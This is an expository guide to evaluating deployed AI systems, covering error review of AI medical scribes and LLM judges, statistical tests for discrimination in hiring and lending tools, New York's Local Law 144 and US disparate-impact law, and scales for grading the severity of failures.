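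The transcript of a consultation is a better reference than a clinician's note. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against the transcripts. Every note contained at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. An AI scribe that recorded the consultation correctly could score lower for disagreeing with such a note.

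#### Agreement between reviewers

If two reviewers disagree about what counts as an error, the error rate depends on who happened to do the review. The percentage of notes on which they agree is a poor measure of consistency, because reviewers who rarely find errors will agree on most notes by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

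Suppose two reviewers each mark 10% of notes as faulty and agree on 90% of all notes. They would agree on 82% by chance alone, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or only 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Detailed criteria can make grading more consistent. When Fox and colleagues had two AI models grade how much particular details mattered, agreement between the models (kappa) was 0.18 without a written rubric. It was 0.66 in a later test with one, though that test also used different models and a larger set of details.

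The strictness of the review can matter more than the reviewer. In *One note in three* (2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. They used AI to search the 565 notes for possible errors and had two models try to refute each one. Under this strict standard, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one error. Two of the products recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. When the researchers changed one model's instruction from strict to lenient, the share of possible errors it accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes counted as faulty, depending on the standard.

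Clinicians upheld 32 of 33 sampled errors, so the strict count contains few false positives. But one of the clinicians, a physician on the research team, also considered all nine rejected errors in one sample to be genuine, which suggests that the strict count is too low. A buyer can't compare two vendors' error rates unless both used the same criteria and the same standard of review. An operator that changes its reviewers' instructions should reassess some old notes, or it may mistake the effect of the new instructions for a change in the product.

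### Using another model as the judge

Expert review is slow and expensive, so many organisations have a second language model assess the output. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 studies of this method. In the 13 studies it compares for agreement between models and experts, the rate ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%.

These averages are less reassuring than they look. In one study, agreement was 80% but kappa was only 0.59. In another, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51%. Li and colleagues also warn that a judge may reward fluent writing, or may have the same blind spots as a model from the same family and so overlook its errors.

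AI judges are particularly weak at detecting omissions, which leave no text for them to check. Fox and colleagues tested this with pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. Guessing would give the faulty note the lower score half the time. Eight versions of an AI judge did so 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission.

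The judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, the two best methods detected only 25% and 37% of notes with omissions, and wrongly flagged 3% and 6% of complete notes. Most of the simpler judges ran on one model family at low-cost settings, and a model from another family did somewhat better, so these rates may not apply to every judge.

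*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in AI judges that assessed chatbot answers to patients' questions. The judges' AUC for identifying incomplete answers was 0.49 to 0.66. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all answers, so the judges saved almost no work. When a judge and a clinician both rated an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched in only 24.6% of cases. An operator that relied on the judge's explanation could therefore correct the wrong thing. The researchers tested GPT-5 Mini and two older models, and current models may do better.

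*AI Consilium* (2026) recommends validating a model judge against physicians separately for each criterion, since agreement on factual accuracy doesn't guarantee agreement on safety or treatment. For an AI scribe, a hospital could have clinicians and the judge each mark omissions and false statements in the same sample of notes, then calculate the judge's sensitivity to each type of error. If the judge catches 90% of false statements but 30% of omissions, the hospital can use it to check for false statements and have clinicians check for omissions.

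## How can an operator tell discrimination from chance?

Almost any set of decisions shows some difference between groups, even when the decisions are fair. An operator first has to measure the size of the difference and how easily chance could have produced it. Neither figure shows the cause, so the operator then has to compare people from different groups who were equally qualified, equally ill or equally likely to repay.

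### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable outcome. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate. Suppose a CV tool advances 200 of 1,000 applicants under 40, and 70 of 500 applicants aged 40 or over. The selection rates are 20% and 14%, so the impact ratio for older applicants is 0.70. At the younger group's rate, 100 older applicants would have advanced instead of 70.

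The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978, give a rule of thumb for such gaps (EEOC, 2024). Agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and a ratio of 0.70 is below that threshold. The Guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group but not age or disability, so an employer who uses the rule to check for age bias is applying it outside its intended scope.

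A gap smaller than the rule's threshold can still count as evidence of discrimination if it is both statistically and practically significant. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small, or if a special recruitment drive brought in an unusual mix of applicants.

The ratio also depends on which outcome the operator counts. A lender that approves 95% of one group and 80% of another has an impact ratio of 0.84, which passes. But it refuses the second group four times as often as the first (20% against 5%). When most people receive the favourable outcome, the operator should compare refusal rates as well.

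### Testing for chance

The two-proportion test compares the gap with the variation that chance would normally produce:

z = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) ÷ √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two groups' selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are their numbers of applicants, and *p* is the combined selection rate. In the example, *p* is 270 ÷ 1,500, or 18%. The denominator is about 2.1 percentage points, so the 6-point gap gives a z of 2.85. By convention, a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is statistically significant, because chance alone would produce a value that extreme less than 5% of the time if both groups had the same underlying rate.

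A smaller employer with a tenth of the applicants can have exactly the same impact ratio and a very different test result.

| | Larger employer | Smaller employer |
|---|---|---|
| Younger applicants advanced | 200 of 1,000 | 20 of 100 |
| Older applicants advanced | 70 of 500 | 7 of 50 |
| Impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| z | 2.85 | 0.90 |
| Chance of a gap at least this large if the underlying rates are equal | 0.4% | 37% |
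| 95% interval for the gap | 2 to 10 points | −6 to 18 points |

The smaller employer's result doesn't rule out discrimination by the tool. The interval includes both a gap of zero and a gap three times as large as the one observed. The four-fifths rule is no more dependable here, because one more successful older applicant would have raised the ratio to 0.80 and satisfied it.

An employer needs roughly 1,500 applicants to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true gap of this size. Many employers will never have that many for one kind of job. In that case, the Guidelines allow evidence from a longer period, or from the same procedure used in the same manner in similar circumstances elsewhere. A small employer can therefore combine results from several years of vacancies, if the tool and its settings didn't change during that time, or ask the vendor for results from comparable customers.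 It can also read a sample of rejected applications and run paired tests, which don't need a large pool of applicants.

For very large operators, even a small difference between groups can be statistically significant, as it can when they measure accuracy. With 100,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 20% and 19.5% give a z of 2.8, although the impact ratio is 0.975.

Two mistakes make chance look like discrimination. An employer that tests 20 fair vacancies separately at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, so it should check a surprising result against new applications. The test also assumes that the applications are independent, but 50 applications from one person provide much less evidence than 50 from different people.

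### Gaps that the overall figures hide

Combining different jobs or branches can conceal a gap or create one. Suppose an employer uses the same tool for warehouse and sales jobs.

| | Younger applicants advanced | Older applicants advanced | Older rate ÷ younger rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 40 of 100 (40%) | 120 of 300 (40%) | 1.00 |
| Sales | 80 of 400 (20%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 0.50 |
| Both | 120 of 500 (24%) | 130 of 400 (32.5%) | 1.35 |

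In sales, older applicants advanced half as often as younger applicants, with a z of 2.3. They advanced more often overall only because most of them applied for the warehouse jobs, where everyone's chances were better. If older people apply mainly for the most competitive jobs, the overall figures can instead show a gap that exists in none of the jobs. The Mantel–Haenszel test avoids both errors by comparing the groups within each vacancy before combining the results.

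The Guidelines can also leave discrimination undetected, because agencies usually don't expect an employer to examine each step if the whole selection process shows no adverse impact. A CV tool could reject too many older applicants, and the final figures would still look balanced if interviewers happened to favour the older applicants who remained. The people the tool wrongly rejected would still have lost their chance. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that a balanced final result is no defence against a claim about one step.

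Groups that combine characteristics, such as Black women, need their own check. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and 10 Black men, 20 White men, 20 Black women and 10 White women advance. Men and women both advance at a rate of 15%, as do Black and White applicants. The ratios for sex and race are therefore both 1.00, although Black men and White women advance half as often as White men and Black women. Combining characteristics also makes each group smaller, so chance is harder to rule out. Even this twofold difference has a z of only 1.98.

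### Error rates and calibration by group

Equal selection rates can still be unfair. A tool could select the best-qualified 20% of men and a random 20% of women, and its impact ratio would be 1.00. Many qualified women would lose their place to less qualified women, and managers might then conclude that women perform worse than men. Unequal rates can also be right, since a sepsis alert should fire more often for a group that has more sepsis.

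The operator has to calculate accuracy measures separately for each group. A hospital would compare sensitivity to see which group's illnesses the alert misses more often. A lender would compare the share of reliable borrowers it refuses in each group, and check whether people given the same risk score default equally often in every group. These comparisons can give conflicting results even when nobody has made a mistake.

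Suppose a credit model gives each applicant either a high or a low score, and the lender accepts everyone with a high score. In both groups, 80% of the people with a high score would repay, and 20% of those with a low score would. The model is therefore perfectly calibrated for each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score, accepted | 50, of whom 40 would repay | 20, of whom 16 would repay |
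| Low score, refused | 50, of whom 10 would repay | 80, of whom 16 would repay |
| All who would repay | 50 of 100 | 32 of 100 |
| Reliable applicants refused | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| Unreliable applicants accepted | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |

A reliable applicant in group B is two and a half times as likely to be refused as one in group A. To lower the refusal rate for reliable applicants in group B to 20%, the lender would have to accept 48 of the group's 80 low-scoring applicants, about 38 of whom would default. It would still refuse applicants in group A with the same score.

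The conflict follows from arithmetic. Let *b* be the base rate, here the share of a group who would repay. PPV is the share of accepted applicants who would repay, and sensitivity is the share of reliable applicants whom the lender accepts. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that:

share of unreliable applicants accepted = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

If PPV and sensitivity are the same in both groups but *b* differs, the left-hand side must differ too, except in trivial cases, such as a model that never makes a mistake or a lender that accepts no one. A better model reduces the conflict but can't remove it.

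An operator therefore has to decide which inequality does the most harm, preferably before it sees the results. For a sepsis alert, that is probably a difference in missed cases. For loan pricing, poor calibration makes one group overpay. An operator should also ask whether the measured base rates reflect real differences between groups. The care-management algorithm was well calibrated to costs, but those costs partly reflected unequal access to care. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits US employers from using different cut-off scores by race or sex.

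### Paired testing

An operator can use a paired test to check how the tool would have treated the same person if they had belonged to another group. The tester copies an application, changes only a detail that signals group membership, such as the name or the graduation year, and runs both versions through the tool with the employer's own job descriptions and settings. The tester should do this in a test environment, so that invented applicants don't take real people's places, and should vary which version goes first.

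Only pairs with different results show the direction of any bias. Suppose a tester runs 500 pairs and the tool treats both versions alike in 450. It advances only the version with a White-associated name in 33 of the remaining pairs, and only the version with a Black-associated name in 17. McNemar's test divides the difference between these counts by the square root of their sum. Here, 16 ÷ √50 gives a z of 2.26, which would rarely occur by chance. Language models can give different answers to identical inputs, so the tester should also run some identical pairs to see how often the results differ anyway.

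An employer can use this method before launch and without personal data about applicants, and it rules out differences in qualifications as an explanation. But, as with the CV audits, it detects only a response to the signal the tester changed. Names can suggest age and social class as well as race or sex, so even a clear result may have more than one explanation.

Paired testing also can't detect a criterion that is applied the same way to everyone but excludes one group more often. Earnest's scoring used college default rates, for example, and changing an applicant's race on the form but not their college would not have changed the score. To find that problem, an operator has to compare the outcomes of real applicants across groups, which requires some knowledge of which groups they belong to.

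### Working without demographic data

Many operators don't know their applicants' ethnicity or whether they have a disability. The simplest solution is a voluntary survey, which the operator stores separately from the application and hides from recruiters and loan officers. Applicants should receive it when they apply, because people who know they were rejected may be less willing to answer. Some groups will still respond less than others. If people who answered were selected at a different rate from people who didn't, that is one sign that the survey results may be skewed.

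In the United States, agencies may infer under the Guidelines that an employer's selection process has an adverse impact if the employer has kept no data and a group is underrepresented in its workforce. Employers with many applicants may keep data on only a suitable sample of them.

The alternative is to infer group membership. A common US method starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to each ethnic group, then adjusts it for the ethnic make-up of the applicant's neighbourhood. The resulting probability can be useful for comparing thousands of people but is often wrong about an individual.

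Errors in the inferred group labels usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose two groups of equal size have true selection rates of 20% and 14%, and the method assigns a fifth of each group to the other. The measured rates become 18.8% and 15.2%, and the impact ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.81, so the tool passes the four-fifths rule only because of the labelling errors. Errors that are related to the outcome can distort the gap in less predictable ways. For example, the method may misclassify Black applicants in mostly White neighbourhoods, who may also have higher incomes. Operators can limit the distortion by checking the inferred labels against a smaller group of people who answered a survey.

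EU data protection law restricts testing for discrimination. It gives extra protection to special categories of data, which include ethnic origin and health, and probably ethnicity inferred from a surname. Age and sex are not special categories, so an EU employer can test for age and sex discrimination more easily.

The AI Act contains an exception for finding and correcting bias. It was originally part of Article 10, on data governance, which Punzi and colleagues include among the provider's core obligations, and it applied only to providers of high-risk systems. The 2026 amendments moved it to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers. Operators can still use the exception only when necessary, and only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties, and delete them once the bias is corrected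 or the retention period ends. A bank could therefore check its own refusals by ethnicity, but it could not simply send the records to its software vendor for analysis.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 was among the first laws to require independent bias audits. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion in the city have had to obtain an audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit reports impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It does not cover age or disability, and the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and still comply. Auditors can also pool data from several employers, which produces larger samples but can hide a problem at a single employer.

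Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, written while the city was drafting its rules, described the law's aim as making employers account for how their systems treat the actual population of job seekers. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had students check 391 employers and found only 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. The rest did not necessarily break the law, which applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs does, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer has no such tool or is ignoring the law.

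The New York State Comptroller's audit of December 2025 found that the city's own inspectors also struggled to identify violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the Comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the city had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) adds that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints. The city has promised to adopt most of the recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

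These findings cover whether employers published audits, not whether their tools discriminate. To check for discrimination, an employer needs its own data for each vacancy, including data on age, and its tool's error rates as well as its selection rates.

### Is a statistical gap against the law?

In US employment law, the doctrine of disparate impact goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 Supreme Court case. The company required a high-school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Court ruled them unlawful without requiring proof that the company intended to discriminate. In 1991, Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination.

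A claimant can start a case by tracing a gap to a particular practice, but the gap does not decide the case because the employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the claimant can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective practice that produces a smaller gap.

#### The federal withdrawal

In May 2023, the EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) explained how employers could assess AI hiring tools for adverse impact. Since President Trump's April 2025 order against disparate-impact enforcement, federal agencies have moved away from such enforcement. The most far-reaching step is a 9 June opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional and that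 the law applies only to practices reflecting a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Under this reading, employers' requirements are presumed to be job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary.

Other agencies followed. The government's personnel office removed the Guidelines from its own hiring rules on 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026). *FTC pares back disparate impact* (Appel, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August. The EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the Guidelines in November, effective January 2027, but according to National Law Review, this would not bind other agencies.

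In December the EEOC also voted 2–1 to stop collecting employers' figures on their workers' race and sex, according to Hsu (2026), in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*. The agency had used such data for six decades to look for signs of discrimination. The reports gave it reason to investigate, but they covered employees rather than applicants, so they could not show which step of a hiring process excluded someone.

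#### The claims that remain

Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out that the Justice Department's opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in the law. Applicants can still sue under Title VII and state law. The opinion expressly does not address the federal age discrimination law, on which the age claims against Workday depend. In allowing those claims, Judge Lin was persuaded by the EEOC's long-standing view that the law protects applicants, according to HR Dive. If the EEOC changes that view, the plaintiffs' position on appeal could weaken.

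States can bring their own cases, as Massachusetts did against Earnest. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups. EU law also prohibits indirect discrimination, in which a neutral practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification.

Whether US lenders can be liable for disparate impact depends on the statute. In January 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review a mortgage lender's liability for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, according to Orrick's *U.S. Supreme Court denies certiorari in discrimination case* (2026). For other loans, claimants rely on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but business groups dispute that it allows disparate impact claims. The CFPB, which writes the Act's rules, moved in November 2025 to remove disparate impact from them.

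#### Arguments for and against

The Office of Legal Counsel's main objection is that holding employers liable for a gap pushes them to decide by race. It cites New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because White candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this was itself discrimination. The Office also argues that nearly every job requirement disadvantages some group, and that justifying a requirement is too burdensome, since the Guidelines list 34 essential items of documentation for one type of validation study alone.

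Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the doctrine in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She argues that it applies the right standard to any screening device, whether a 1960s test or an AI model, which is whether the device measures what the job requires. AI tools can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain.

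Burrows has the stronger case on AI. A model can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it, so a law that requires proof of intent will miss many failures in this field. Presuming that a requirement is job-related is also hard to justify when a model derived it from past data and no one at the company chose it. Applicants can't inspect the model, so they will struggle to prove which feature caused a gap or to propose a better feature.

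The objection about incentives still matters to operators, because an employer that adjusts a tool until the selection rates match may be treating individuals differently by race, and may also be making its error rates less equal. The Office of Legal Counsel regards even a neutral change as discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. An employer is safer treating a gap as a reason to investigate. If it finds that the tool rewards a degree that doesn't predict performance, it can remove the criterion for that reason and record the evidence.

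The law may soon change again. In October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case about race in middle-school admissions, and Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* reports that the ruling could affect how disparate impact works in employment.

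## How is the severity of a failure graded?

After measuring a failure, operators still have to judge how severe it is so they can decide how urgently to act. For a hospital alert that missed one diagnosis, medical safety specialists grade the injury and usually combine that grade with how likely the injury is. For a CV tool that turned away thousands of women, human rights specialists ask how grave the violation is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can undo it.

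### Grading an injury

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Each manufacturer defines its own severity levels, but the accompanying guidance, ISO/TR 24971, suggests five.

| Level | Result |
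|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death |
| Critical | Permanent impairment or irreversible injury |
| Serious | Injury or impairment that needs medical or surgical treatment |
| Minor | Temporary injury or impairment that needs no treatment |
| Negligible | Inconvenience or temporary discomfort |

The guidance also suggests five bands of probability, from "improbable" (less than one in a million) through "remote", "occasional" and "probable" to "frequent" (at least one in a thousand). The manufacturer decides in advance which combinations of severity and probability it will accept. For example, it might accept a remote chance of a minor injury but not of death.

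A failure with a low probability can still harm many people. If a sepsis alert makes a fatal error for one in every 200,000 patients it monitors, the probability of that error is "remote", but 20 patients would die each year if hospitals used the alert for four million patients a year.

Hospitals often grade medication errors on an index from the US National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP). The index classifies events that have already happened, so it leaves out probability.

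| Category | What happened |
|---|---|
| A | Circumstances could have led to an error |
| B | An error occurred but did not reach the patient |
| C | The error reached the patient but did no harm |
| D | The patient needed monitoring to confirm there was no harm, or treatment to prevent it |
| E | Temporary harm that needed treatment |
| F | Temporary harm that led to a hospital stay or prolonged one |
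| G | Permanent harm |
| H | The patient needed treatment to stay alive |
| I | Death |

Categories E to I require only that the error may have contributed to the harm. The Council also counts an omission as an error that reaches the patient. A hospital that adapted the index to AI would therefore assign category C or higher to a missed alert that delayed treatment.

The two scales can grade the same fault very differently. If an AI scribe writes the wrong drug into a note and the clinician corrects the draft before signing it, the error is in category B. If nobody notices and the patient dies, it is in category I. Under ISO 14971 the severity is the same in both cases, because it is based on the harm that could happen. A hospital needs the grade for actual harm to decide what it owes the patient, and the grade for possible harm to decide how quickly to fix the scribe.

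### Grading a violation of rights

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, judge severity by three criteria:

- scale, or how grave the effect is on the people concerned
- scope, or how many people it affects
- irremediable character, or how far it is impossible to restore those people to a position at least equivalent to the one they were in before

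Under the Principles, a company ranks the harms it has identified against each other rather than assigning them numbered levels. It deals first with the most severe harms and any that delay would make impossible to undo. The UN human rights office's interpretive guide says that a harm can be severe on one criterion alone. The guide also gives probability a smaller role than ISO 14971 does, since a low probability does not by itself justify postponing work on a severe harm.

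Operators have some control over the third criterion. Good records let a lender reconsider the people it wrongly refused. An employer can't do the same if it deleted the rejected applications, and even if it kept them, the jobs may no longer be available.

### What the European Commission considers serious

The Commission's draft guidance takes its list of serious health harms largely from EU guidance on medical devices. *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* includes:

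- a life-threatening illness or injury
- temporary or permanent impairment of part of the body or how it works
- a condition that requires a hospital stay or prolongs one
- medical or surgical treatment to prevent either of the first two
- a chronic disease, or a psychological illness that stops someone carrying on important activities
- fetal distress, fetal death or a birth defect

This threshold is low. A failed alert that kept a patient in hospital for an extra night would meet it. A failure might also meet it if the patient escaped injury only because of unplanned treatment, which is category D on the NCC MERP index.

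The threshold for infringements of rights is much higher. The Commission's test of significant, large-scale interference requires an infringement to be severe in both scale and scope, whereas either is enough under the UN guide. The draft has no criterion for whether the infringement can be undone. If a hiring tool unlawfully ended one person's career, the harm would probably fall below this threshold, even though one person's extra night in hospital would meet the threshold for harm to health.

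The wording of the AI Act gives critics a good argument against this reading. Article 3 requires harm to health, property or the environment to be "serious", and disruption of infrastructure to be "serious and irreversible", but it does not say that infringements of rights must be serious. The Commission acknowledges the difference, but replies that the reporting duty covers only "serious incidents" and that authorities would otherwise receive reports that call for no action.

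The practical concern is reasonable, but the textual argument is weak. *Article 3* defines "serious incident", and an infringement of rights is one of the results that satisfy the definition. If the term itself already required seriousness, the legislators would not have needed to repeat the word "serious" for the other results. A large-scale requirement is also hard to apply early on, because discrimination often first appears as one person's complaint. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the definition leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

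### Grading medical advice from language models

A language model can make several errors in one answer, and some matter far more than others. *First, do NOHARM* (2025, updated July 2026) grades each error separately. The researchers started with 100 written questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford Health Care, altered to hide the patients' identities. They added ten variations of each, with details that did not affect the right advice, for a total of 1,100 questions.

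For the 100 original cases, the researchers compiled 4,249 actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a blood test or prescribing a steroid. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. The rating determines both the type of error and its severity.

| Rating | If the AI recommends the option | If the AI leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Severe harm | No error |
| 2 | Moderate harm | No error |
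| 3 | Mild harm | No error |
| 4–6 | Uncertain, no harm level | Uncertain, no harm level |
| 7 | No error | Mild harm |
| 8 | No error | Moderate harm |
| 9 | No error | Severe harm |

An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it so. Otherwise it dropped to the next level down.

The researchers tested 20 language models and four tools that look up medical sources for clinicians. Following a system's advice could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The clinical tools did better than the general-purpose models, and every model did better than giving no advice.

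These are rates of potential harm in selected cases, and the researchers warn against reading them as rates of injury in clinics. A doctor might add the missing test without being told. An AI judge compared the answers with the physicians' ratings, and often scored an action as missing when the answer implied it but did not state it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which the models may not have treated as part of the task. But the judge agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.80 versus 0.78), so careless grading is unlikely to explain the results.

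Newer results mostly concern overall scores. Lazarus (2026), in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw in OpenEvidence, OpenAI*, reports that Doximity Ask, a tool for doctors, came first in July, ahead of models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. One company had asked the researchers to repeat its test because it was updating its system at the time, and the study gives both results. The chief executive of OpenEvidence, a competitor of Doximity, objected to retests. In November 2026 Medscape announced a score of 88.6% for its own model, ahead of 86.2% for the next best, but gave no rate of severe errors.

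A hospital choosing a tool needs that rate, because the overall score combines helpful advice with errors of every severity. It should also ask for results on the cases the researchers have kept private, because a tool may have been trained on the 30% they published. When the researchers deliberately trained a model on the published cases, it did almost perfectly on them and clearly worse on the rest.

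The NOHARM study needed 12,747 expert ratings, and few operators could pay for that many. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes that a panel of language models grade the harm instead, including psychological and economic harm, which the NOHARM physicians did not rate. Such a panel would need validation against clinicians, like any other AI judge.

### Severity-weighted failure budgets

A failure budget sets how much failure an operator will tolerate from a system, with grave failures counting for more than minor ones. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, gives each critical failure 3 points, each high-severity failure 2, each medium one 1 and each low one 0.5. The share of the budget that a system has used is:

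share used = (total points ÷ thousands of requests) ÷ points allowed per thousand requests

Bajaj allows 1 point per thousand requests for decisions such as lending or medical triage, 5 for customer service, 20 for internal tools and 100 for experiments.

In an invented example, a credit assistant handles 100,000 requests in a month and has one critical and one high-severity failure. Together these count for 5 points, or 0.05 per thousand requests, so the assistant has used 5% of its budget, which is "healthy" by Bajaj's thresholds. Bajaj's table mistakenly gives 50% and the status "warning".

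Even when calculated correctly, the budget allows the assistant 33 critical failures a month at this volume, and the limit rises with use. Dividing failures by the number of requests helps to distinguish a system that has become more harmful from one that is only busier, a distinction that Mengesha and colleagues also consider essential. But if the lender handles ten times as many applications, ten times as many people can suffer the same harm before anyone has to act.

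The formula also does not define what counts as one failure. If a faulty update lowers thousands of scores, a lender that records it as one critical event uses 3 points, while a lender that counts every affected applicant exceeds the budget immediately.

The formula also includes only the failures that someone has noticed. Bajaj collected 50 incidents, of which 36 came from public records and 14 are synthetic, composed from anonymised company cases, although the paper's abstract calls all 50 "real-world". The main figure excludes the synthetic cases and classifies 19 of the 36 public ones (53%) as silent. This can't be the share of all failures that are silent, because public records don't include failures that nobody discovered.

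An error budget is still useful for deciding in advance how many moderate errors are too many. For deaths or discrimination, an operator is better off with a rule that a single case triggers an investigation.

### Three failures on both kinds of scale

A sepsis alert might miss a patient, who then dies because treatment came too late. A CV tool might reject 5,000 applicants because they are women. A credit scoring system might issue wrong scores for three weeks, leaving more than 600,000 people with scores at least 10 points too low, as happened at Equifax.

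| | Missed diagnosis | Rejected applicants | Wrong credit scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/TR 24971 level | Catastrophic | No injury to grade | No injury to grade |
| NCC MERP category | I | None fits | None fits |
| Scale | Very high | High | Low for most, high for anyone who lost a home |
| Scope | One person | 5,000 people | More than 600,000 people |
| Can anyone undo it? | No | Partly | Mostly, if lenders can find the people affected |
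| Serious under the Commission's draft? | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, as no group was singled out |

The injury scales work well for the missed diagnosis, but they rate the recruitment and credit failures the same as a harmless glitch. An employer that used a medical device manufacturer's severity levels could exclude women for years without recording anything above "negligible".

The criteria for rights cover all three cases but don't clearly rank them. The death is worst in scale and can't be undone. The hiring failure is grave and affects thousands of people. If one in 20 of them would have been hired, 250 lost a job and the other 4,750 lost a fair chance at one. The credit error has by far the largest scope, but most of the people affected may not have applied for a loan in those three weeks.

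### Why multiplying the grades can mislead

Many organisations number the levels and multiply the numbers to try to get a single ranking. These numbers are ordinal, meaning they show which level is worse but not by how much.

Suppose a hospital numbers the five ISO levels of severity and probability from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two numbers to score each risk. A remote chance of death scores 5 × 2 = 10, and a frequent minor injury scores 2 × 5 = 10. Among a million patients, the first could mean five deaths and the second 2,000 temporary injuries that need no treatment. The equal scores then treat one death as equivalent to 400 minor injuries, a ratio the hospital never chose. If the hospital numbered the severity levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 instead, the levels would stay in the same order, but the remote chance of death would score 32 and the frequent minor injury would still score 10.

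Multiplying the criteria for rights also underrates severe harm to one person. On scales of 1 to 5, the missed diagnosis might get 5 for scale, 1 for scope and 5 for being impossible to undo, a product of 25. The rejected applicants might get 4, 4 and 3, a product of 48. Because a harm to one person gets 1 for scope, it could not score more than 25 out of 125, however terrible it was. That contradicts the UN guide, under which one criterion can be enough to make a harm severe.

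Adding up weighted errors raises the same difficulty. Suppose one AI tool makes one error of the worst level and another makes ten of the mildest. With Bajaj's weights, the first tool scores 3 and the second 5, so the second looks worse. *First, do NOHARM* counts a mild error as 1, a moderate one as 8 and a severe one as 24, so the tools score 24 and 10, and the first looks worse. The researchers chose these weights because small changes to them hardly altered the ranking of the systems. That is a sensible basis for comparing products, but it doesn't show that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

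Averages can hide the worst cases too. *IatroBench* (2026) uses a scale of 0 to 4 to grade the harm from what a model leaves out. Across nine scenarios about reducing the harm from risky behaviour, GPT-5.2 averaged less harm than Llama 4 (about 1.8 compared with 2.2), but it scored the maximum of 4 in one scenario, while Llama 4 never scored above 3.

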